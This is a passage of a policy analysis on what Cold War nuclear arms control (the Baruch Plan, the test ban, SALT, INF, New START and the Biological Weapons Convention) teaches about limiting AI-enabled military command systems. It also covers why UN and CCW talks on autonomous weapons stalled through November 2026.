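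Even good results from such an experiment would cover only one side of a crisis. The United States could use AI both to give its president eight more minutes to decide and to find Chinese mobile missile launchers eight minutes sooner. Chinese leaders could not see the first use but would have good reason to fear the second, because they would rely partly on those launchers to retaliate.

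## When did rivals limit nuclear arms, and why did it work or fail?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War while they prepared for nuclear war with each other. Their first attempt, in 1946, produced no agreement, but later agreements limited tests, missiles and warheads. The table lists the main cases, along with a biological weapons ban that had no inspectors.

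| Proposal or agreement | What it would limit | How the parties would check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | An international owner with inspectors | The Soviet Union refused it |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own instruments | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote sensors | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
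| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote sensors | Expired in 1977 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspectors and satellites | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
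| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | On-site inspectors, data exchanges and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own the mines, materials and plants that a state needs to make a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* traces the idea to an earlier American report that relied more on this monopoly than on inspectors. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no Security Council member could veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its own bombs once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one.

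Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would first ban the bomb, then discuss how to check that everyone had obeyed.

Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. Gromyko's required the Americans to give up the weapon they were counting on to offset the Soviet army in Europe, before any inspector could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union then vetoed it in the Security Council.

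Smaller steps might have reduced the risk. For example, the Americans could have dismantled a tenth of their bombs each time the Soviet Union opened a tenth of its nuclear sites, so that neither side could lose much at any stage. But probably neither side wanted the final result. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he agreed in November 1946 to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal after an adviser warned that his diplomats appeared to oppose all verification. That improved the Soviet position in the debate, but the bomb programme continued. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

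### Three inspections or seven

Fear of fallout led the two sides to resume negotiations. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost twice the expected force and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* describes how public alarm grew as people learned that no region had escaped the fallout.

In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the scientists agreed on a network of 170 monitoring posts that would detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then paused their tests and began to negotiate a permanent ban.

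The talks stalled over underground tests, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors and first asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample about a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, and at times none. By February 1963, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets were offering two or three. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

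The first American figure implies about 100 unexplained tremors a year. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among them, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site when they visited one. Their chance of catching at least one test would be 14 percent with three visits, 31 percent with seven and 68 percent with 20. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites. None of these quotas would make detection certain, so the dispute was about how much risk of exposure would deter cheating. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect system because the risk of exposure could still deter cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one.

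Soviet leaders worried instead about what inspectors would learn. Khrushchev called the inspectors spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason for suspicion, since Eisenhower hoped inspections would help open up Soviet society. Each extra visit might therefore harm the Soviet Union even if it never cheated. Confusion over the number of inspections made matters worse. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials came away from two informal meetings, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

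In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for on-site inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They finished the text within ten days.

The treaty reduced fallout and the protests against it, and both governments kept the right to develop new weapons through underground tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, supported it on conditions that included further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public-health success but also point out that it contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine.

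### Counting missiles from space

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could verify a broader agreement without entering each other's territory. Each relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide missiles from them. A launch silo is a large hole in the ground that takes many months to build, so satellites could count silos fairly reliably.

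The SALT I agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the ABM Treaty restricted the defences that might shoot such missiles down. The two forces were unequal, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. During the talks the number of Soviet land-based missiles rose from about 1,000 to 1,500 while the American number stayed at 1,054, but the United States had more long-range bombers and more warheads. The United States gained a halt to a Soviet build-up of some 200 missiles a year, and the Soviet Union gained a limit on American defences, which had been planned for 12 sites. Both also avoided a race in which each new defence would have given the other side a reason to build more missiles.

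The ABM Treaty is unusually relevant to command systems because it limited part of a warning network. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could warn of an attack but would be much less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that this broke the treaty, and later dismantled the radar. Remote sensors caught this violation, but the radar was a building many storeys high, and its location and direction revealed much of what it could do.

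### How multiple warheads got through

SALT I counted launchers, not warheads. The United States was already fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and hit a separate target with each. The agreement's text, reprinted by the National Academies, expressly permitted modernisation. Over the next decade, the United States and the Soviet Union added 12,000 warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*.

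The new missiles also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use its whole force to destroy 500 of the enemy's missiles. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 with 200 missiles and have 800 left. An official Defense Department history describes a similar real danger, that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could wipe out America's best land-based ones.

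American officials could have tried harder to ban missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) before deploying them. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, describes a fight between supporters of a ban in the State Department and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger expected MIRVs to restore American superiority, and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Arms Control Wonk (2016) doubts that he was being candid, and argues that he and the other main participants knew exactly what would follow. If that is right, better forecasts would not have helped much, because the United States wanted to use its lead while it had one.

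Timing also affected verification. Before multiple-warhead missiles were in service, each side could have watched for flight tests from a distance. Afterwards, a satellite could see a missile but not how many warheads were under its nose cone. Potter (1977) calls it a myth that deployment had permanently ended the chance of a verifiable ban. Later treaties partly support this view, because they let inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads. But these inspections were much more intrusive than monitoring flight tests, and by then generals on both sides had built their plans around the weapons.

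### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed the kind of on-site inspection that Khrushchev had refused in 1963. Soviet and American inspectors visited the other side's bases, watched missiles being destroyed and lived for years beside a factory in each country to check what came out. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end an expensive confrontation, accepted this openness.

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The treaty removed a large force of Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe's cities and bases, as well as American missiles in West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. This gave leaders more time to decide in a crisis, which is also the aim of most proposals to slow military AI.

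The INF Treaty banned whole classes of missile, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that several Cold War treaties took this approach. States gave up some conventional missiles that were of little concern, because a ban on only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

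New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 on-site inspections of the other side a year. The inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* reports that Donald Trump wants a new deal that includes China. But China has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000. Beijing would see a freeze at those levels much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to lock in a rival's lead.

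### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire category of weapons but gives no inspectors the right to look for them. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992. States spent years drafting a verification protocol, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

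Inspections might not have caught all of this, because a vaccine plant has much of the equipment it would need to make weapons. But the Soviet leadership did not have to plan for inspections. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they check compliance. New START gets 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted factors such as inspectors' access, but the gap is large. The researchers attribute the strongest systems to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand inspections of each other.

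Strong verification has been unusual. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counts 128 arms control agreements between 1817 and 2021, nearly 40 percent of which have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### Would the same conditions hold for command systems?

The nuclear agreements that worked met most of five conditions: they limited objects or events that the other side could count, neither side was far ahead, both sides feared what would happen without a deal, cheating on a dangerous scale would have taken a long time, and each government could win support at home. Half a dozen treaties between the same two countries are too few to show which of these conditions is essential, but command systems fall short on most of them.

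Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show which decisions a headquarters has handed to software. Lamberth and Scharre expect that an adversary could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control. AI does need physical equipment, though, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues, according to Hatz's review of research on the nuclear comparison, that verification could become manageable if it focused on hardware such as chips. Counting chips would still reveal little about how long an officer had to approve a strike.

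**Parity.** In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each see roughly what the other had and trade one advantage for another. Today, the United States has used its command software in a war, but outsiders can't tell how much of China's works. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours limits on AI because it is behind and wants to slow the leader. Chinese officials could just as easily see an American proposal for a freeze as an attempt to preserve a lead. Parity also becomes harder to define as more countries join. The most important Cold War treaties needed only two governments to agree, but Russia, Ukraine and NATO's members are also buying or building command systems.

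Rivals have less shared fear of AI command systems than they had of nuclear weapons. Fallout from nuclear tests reached the testing countries' own children, whereas the victims of targeting software's mistakes are usually on the other side. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to create a common view of the danger. Another obstacle is that commanders value these systems. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially useful. For example, states have largely renounced chemical weapons but kept the far more destructive nuclear ones.

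An accidental nuclear war is the clearest exception, since it could destroy both countries. The Cuban missile crisis made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more interested in a test ban. A serious false alarm involving AI might have a similar effect, but waiting for one would be dangerous.

**Slow breakout.** Breakout is a rapid move from keeping an agreement to breaking it in a way that changes the military balance. Suppose a treaty allows 1,000 missiles and one side secretly builds ten extra a month. After six months it has a 6 percent advantage, and the other side has had half a year to notice and respond. With software, a state could show inspectors a version that makes officers wait ten minutes before approving a strike, then install one without the delay on every terminal that night. Lamberth and Scharre see such updates after inspectors leave as a central weakness of on-site inspection.

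Software breakout would have some drawbacks. Officers who had trained with the delay might perform badly without it, and a larger system might need more computing capacity. But a state could let its officers practise with the fast version in simulators, and it would gain most by switching just before a war, when rivals would have no time to respond.

**Domestic support.** Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs over to the 1963 test ban by promising them more underground tests. A president who wanted to limit command software would face a Pentagon whose leaders have told it to move faster, and would probably have to offer something similar, such as a free hand with AI for supply and maintenance. Companies would also keep improving the models that command systems use, even if every army stopped ordering new systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine-learning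 models in 2023 and governments built two. Private contractors also made missiles, but they had no huge civilian market for them.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Dodge and Hochberg call arms control for AI a "category error". They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains the phrase. They argue that counting weapons and capping the total cannot work for a general-purpose technology, because the same model can write a legal brief and then an email scam, with nothing for an inspector to see. They also argue that the Soviet Union cheated persistently, that China would do the same, and that Washington should instead deny its rivals advanced chips and the tools to make them.

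Their first argument is strong against a general cap on AI, but weaker against narrower limits. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect, and set no limit on the number of bombs. A limit on command systems could also apply to a particular use, such as letting software order a nuclear launch. But a change in launch procedures may leave no trace outside the building, whereas an atmospheric test spreads radioactive debris around the world.

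The history of cheating is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The largest known Soviet violation broke a treaty that had no inspectors. But satellites exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar, and under the INF Treaty Soviet crews destroyed more than 1,800 missiles in front of American inspectors. This suggests that states should avoid limits they cannot check, unless they could tolerate cheating by the other side. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted some risk of secret tests because he thought unrestricted testing by all countries would be more dangerous.

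Lamberth and Scharre prefer an older comparison, the period between 1868 and 1938, when the leading military powers met more than 15 times to discuss limits on new industrial weapons such as submarines, aircraft and poison gas. Like AI, engines and chemistry were general-purpose technologies, and diplomats restricted particular weapons without trying to stop the science. Many of the rules failed because their drafters guessed wrongly about how armies would use the weapons. An early ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters. A rule that covers only "language models" in command centres could fail the same way if developers switched to another kind of model.

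The nuclear record can be useful even if it does not closely match the case of AI command centres. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that many use the comparison more to think clearly about strategy, or to learn what will not work, than to copy a treaty. One lesson from SALT I is that a limit on one thing can push competition into another, as its cap on launchers pushed competition into warheads. If two states capped the chips in their command centres, engineers would have a stronger reason to get more out of each chip, and might remove safety checks that use processing time.

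The legal scholar Matthijs Maas draws three lessons from nuclear weapons for military AI. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France and China) have publicly committed themselves to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. These commitments give diplomats the beginnings of a norm to build on, but they are easy to keep until there is a crisis.

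Maas also finds that organised communities of experts can help start arms control. The Geneva scientists of 1958 gave their governments a common account of what instruments could detect, and the moratorium followed within months. But shared expertise didn't settle how many inspectors Khrushchev would admit. In 1963, when the talks were stuck, he dismissed the Western scientists who favoured inspection, saying they were government employees trying to bring in spies.

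The third lesson is that a limit may need to require more than human approval. Maas argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the way the parts of a complex system interact, even when each part works as designed. He concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. If he is right, states could comply with a treaty that required only a human signature before each strike and still face much of the danger. The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had the authority to say no, but they also had separate sensors to consult and enough time to consult them.

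Multiple warheads also show why it helps to act before a weapon is in service. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, apply a similar idea to AI laboratories, which they say can change global security faster than states can write rules. They focus mainly on weapons of mass destruction, not command software. Their publisher, Arms Control Today, summarises the proposal as a joint effort by governments, companies and experts to shape the technology before early choices become constraints.

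A limit on targeting software would come late, since Maven is already in wide use. It is probably not too late to limit software that advises on or carries out a nuclear launch. No nuclear power is known to rely on AI for that decision, so no general would have to give up a system already in use. The two governments also come closest to sharing a fear of the outcome in this area. Unfortunately, nuclear command networks are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and neither government would readily let the other's inspectors near them.

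## Why have multilateral talks on military AI moved so slowly?

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and have yet to start negotiating a treaty. Talks about the software that advises commanders began years later and have produced even less. The Geneva talks of November 2026 stalled over whether governments would accept the word "negotiate". Slower progress in AI would hardly have settled that dispute, though people often blame the slow pace of talks on AI moving faster than institutions can.

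Most of the diplomacy has taken place in four settings.

| Forum | Subject | Who decides | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Autonomous weapons | Its 128 member states, by consensus | Two more years to draft an "instrument" |
| UN General Assembly | Any subject, including AI in command systems | All UN members, by majority vote, but without binding force | Yearly resolutions and one three-day meeting |
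| Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits | All military AI | Each government chooses whether to endorse the final text | Three non-binding texts |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | All military AI and autonomy | The United States led the drafting, and other governments choose whether to endorse it | One non-binding text with nearly 60 endorsers |

### How the Geneva conference ended

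The CCW dates from 1980. Its members add protocols that each restrict a particular kind of weapon, and they added the most recent in 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. In 2016 they set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. A United Nations record shows that in 2023 they asked the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". An instrument can be anything from a binding treaty to a non-binding statement of intentions.

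The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, a total of six working weeks.

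The members began meeting on 16 November to decide. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It reportedly objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil-society groups (EconoTimes, *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposed text during the rest of the week.

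| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

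Løvold supports a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same result. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

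The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on negotiations. Three years' work has brought some progress, since the experts must now write an instrument, whereas in 2023 they were asked only for a set of elements for one. A diplomat quoted by Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, said that a protocol at least "remains a possibility", though any member can still refuse one in 2028.

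### Large majorities in New York

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. Every UN member has a seat on the Assembly's First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions each autumn before they go to the full Assembly. The committee has voted on autonomous weapons four years in a row.

| Year | What the resolution sought | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
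|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | States' views and a report by the Secretary-General | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | Completed elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The 2023 count comes from a United Nations press release. The next two come from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly's votes are similar. It adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

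Support was so broad in 2023 that it had little room to grow. The majority stayed about the same size even as the requests became more ambitious each year, so most governments seem to have meant what they voted for. On 29 October 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, which had abstained in 2023, was not among them. Three weeks later, the outcome at the CCW was the one that two of those five states wanted.

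Voting for a resolution is also a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty. JURIST cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Since 163 states voted for the resolution, dozens apparently want negotiations but have not committed themselves to binding rules. The European Union, for example, backed an "ambitious negotiating mandate" in Geneva but left the legal form open.

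AI-enabled command systems come under a separate and much newer series of resolutions, on AI in the military domain generally. The United States voted for the first in 2024. In 2025 the First Committee approved another by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, but the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats said the resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralised control over a critical technology" (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

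A UN resolution set up a three-day meeting of governments and outside organisations in Geneva, held from 15 to 17 June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls it the first such meeting under UN auspices. Under the resolution's terms, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), states could share their views on a report by the Secretary-General and UNODA would then write a factual summary, but nobody had a mandate to draft a rule.

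A third resolution deals with AI in nuclear command and control. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons, proposed it in October 2025, according to the United Nations' record of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Roughly 115 states voted for it in the First Committee, far fewer than for the other two, and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it. American policy already keeps a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, so the United States probably objected less to the principle than to letting other states define it.

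### The summits and the American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits so that governments, companies and researchers could discuss military AI outside the UN. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action". The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

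About 60 governments also endorsed the "blueprint for action" from the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. It was more specific, and included keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the number of governments endorsing fell to 35 of the 85 present, and neither the United States nor China endorsed.

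The United States had presented its own text at The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 governments have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. It is the most relevant of these documents to command systems because it expressly covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it accept that they should test a system throughout its life, train its users to resist automation bias, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American officials removed that before other governments endorsed the declaration in November 2023.

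### One objection is enough

The CCW works by consensus, which in practice gives each of its 128 members a veto, so even a very popular text can fail. If each member independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all 128 would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. Governments don't decide independently, and a small state will often accept a text it dislikes to avoid opposing it alone, but Russia and the United States have much less to fear from doing so.

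A state can also use the rule to stop a discussion before it begins. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes earlier meetings at which governments refused to confirm the rules of procedure or blocked other participants. The report also says it was hard to find a delegation willing to chair the 2026 conference. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meets under shortened format*, the members' 2025 meeting shrank from three days to one and dealt only with administrative and procedural decisions.

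But in 1995 states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons under the same convention and the same consensus rule. The ban affected laser programmes in both the United States and China, but these lasers were of limited military use, and many people found deliberately blinding soldiers repugnant. The consensus rule lets one unwilling government hold up all the others, but it does little harm when no government strongly objects.

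The consensus rule also helps keep governments with powerful armed forces in the CCW, because other members cannot outvote them. A treaty on command software that the United States, China and Russia all ignored would leave the race almost unchanged.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Delegates at the Geneva talks spent years trying to define autonomous weapons. A broad definition could cover landmines, or the guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, while a narrow one could exclude almost everything. In 2018 China proposed that the term should apply only to lethal weapons that need no human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn by themselves in ways that exceed people's expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could support banning it without giving anything up.

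The difficulty of defining lethal autonomous weapons was probably not the main obstacle by November 2026, though it is a real problem, since a Patriot battery changes category when its crew switches it to auto-fire. In September, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons. Eleven weeks later, the same countries could not agree to negotiate about them. Løvold considers the September text heavily watered down, so vague wording may have hidden some of the disagreement. Still, if uncertainty about the subject had been holding governments back, the text should have made agreement easier in November.

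### Command software falls outside the main talks

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would leave most of what Maven does untouched. When Maven nominates a target and an officer approves it, a person has made the decision, so the weapon is not autonomous by any of the usual definitions, whether the officer spent an hour on the decision or ten seconds. Before the conference, Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asked what an instrument on autonomous weapons would do about the challenges of "algorithmic warfare". It would probably do very little about targeting software that leaves the final decision to a person.

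A ban on autonomous weapons could make AI-enabled command centres more attractive. An army that needed a person to approve every strike could keep most of its speed by having AI recommend strikes for that person to approve at the press of a button. The SALT I cap on missile launchers had a similar side effect, since it encouraged both sides to put more warheads on each missile.

The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The effect of such rules would depend heavily on how negotiators define "meaningful". They could define it by the time and information an officer has, as well as by the officer's approval. The rules would then cover the software that supplies the information.

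The focus on weapons made sense when the talks began in 2014. No software could then read intelligence reports or draft a plan of attack, but people could easily imagine an armed robot, and campaigners could build a movement against it. The UN has begun to widen the subject. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, records that the Secretary-General published his first report on AI in the military domain in 2025. But a treaty on autonomous weapons will probably come sooner than one on military AI as a whole, because expert meetings on weapons have gone on for a decade and the wider subject has had only three days of them.

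### What the leading powers want

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It voted against all four resolutions on autonomous weapons, and its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said in November that it was "premature" to develop restrictions or bans. Rules for a technology that is still changing could indeed fail, as the early ban on poison gas did. But a government can call limits premature every year until its army depends on the system, and then say that limits would be too disruptive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, observing that people can change a technology most easily before they know what harm it will do.

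In 2023 and 2024 the United States voted for the resolutions, endorsed the summit texts and promoted its own declaration, but from 2025 it voted against the resolutions, and in 2026 it declined to endorse the summit text. The United States had never supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so a second Biden administration or a Harris administration might also have resisted one in Geneva, though neither would probably have voted against a three-day meeting.

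China's motives are harder to infer. It endorsed the first summit's text but not the next two, and it abstained in a 2023 vote on autonomous weapons. If China favours limits to slow the leading state, as Dodge and Hochberg argue, it has passed up some easy chances to press for them. China may have thought that these texts would not restrain anyone, or disliked a process that American allies had organised. It could also be avoiding commitments until it knows how good its own systems will be.

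When one of these governments declines to endorse a text, the others have less reason to accept a limit. American officials can point out that China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, and Chinese officials can now reply that the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text. Either government might still accept a limit if its rival did, but each refusal makes the other easier to defend at home.

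### Promises that governments can drop

Because the summit texts and the Political Declaration are not binding, governments could agree on them quickly. The United States presented the declaration in February 2023, and dozens of states had endorsed it by the end of the year. Governments could also include decision-support software, which they might have kept out of a treaty. Officials who write training courses or purchasing contracts can use such a text without waiting for a parliament to ratify it.

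The declaration's weakness became clear less than three years later, when Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 put speed first, with a 30-day deadline for new commercial models. The declaration had committed the United States politically to rigorous testing of military AI. The two documents do not flatly contradict each other, since the Pentagon could in theory test a model rigorously in under a month. But if another government doubted that it had done so, the declaration would give that government no right to inspect, or even to receive an answer.

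Non-binding texts can lead to binding ones when governments build on them. The fall from about 60 endorsements to 35 suggests that governments at the summits have not been doing so. Some may have been put off because the texts had become more detailed, and others may have followed the United States in not endorsing them.

### Has technology outrun the diplomats?

The calendar gives some support to the idea that it has.

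| Year | Diplomacy | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | CCW members set up an expert group | The Pentagon starts Maven to search drone footage |
| 2019 | The group agrees on 11 general principles | The Pentagon starts planning its joint command network |
| 2023 | First REAIM summit, Political Declaration and first Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Language models come into wide public use |
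| 2024 | Second REAIM summit and first Assembly resolution on military AI | The Pentagon signs a $480 million Maven contract |
| 2025 | The Assembly schedules three days of talks on military AI | NATO buys a version of Maven |
| 2026 | The three-day meeting takes place, and the CCW agrees to "elaborate" an instrument | American forces use Maven against Iran, and its users double in nine months |

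In the time diplomats took to move from one expert group to a slightly stronger one, Maven grew from a tool for tired video analysts into the main targeting software used in a war. The talks could lag in the same way over the next two years. If the Pentagon's suppliers release a new model every three months, commanders will have received about eight more by the time the experts' mandate expires at the end of 2028.

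A treaty doesn't have to keep up with every new AI model. A rule that an officer must have ten minutes and access to the original sensor data before approving a strike would mean the same thing whichever model nominated the target. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted since 1995 even though lasers have improved greatly. Fast progress mainly harms rules that describe a technology in detail, and negotiators can avoid writing such rules.

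Diplomats have worked much faster when governments wanted them to. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the text of the test ban within ten days, once they had dropped the part they could not agree on. In 1996, after the CCW had failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty outside that forum, and they signed one 14 months later. A similar group led by Norway agreed on a ban on cluster munitions in about 15 months in 2007 and 2008.

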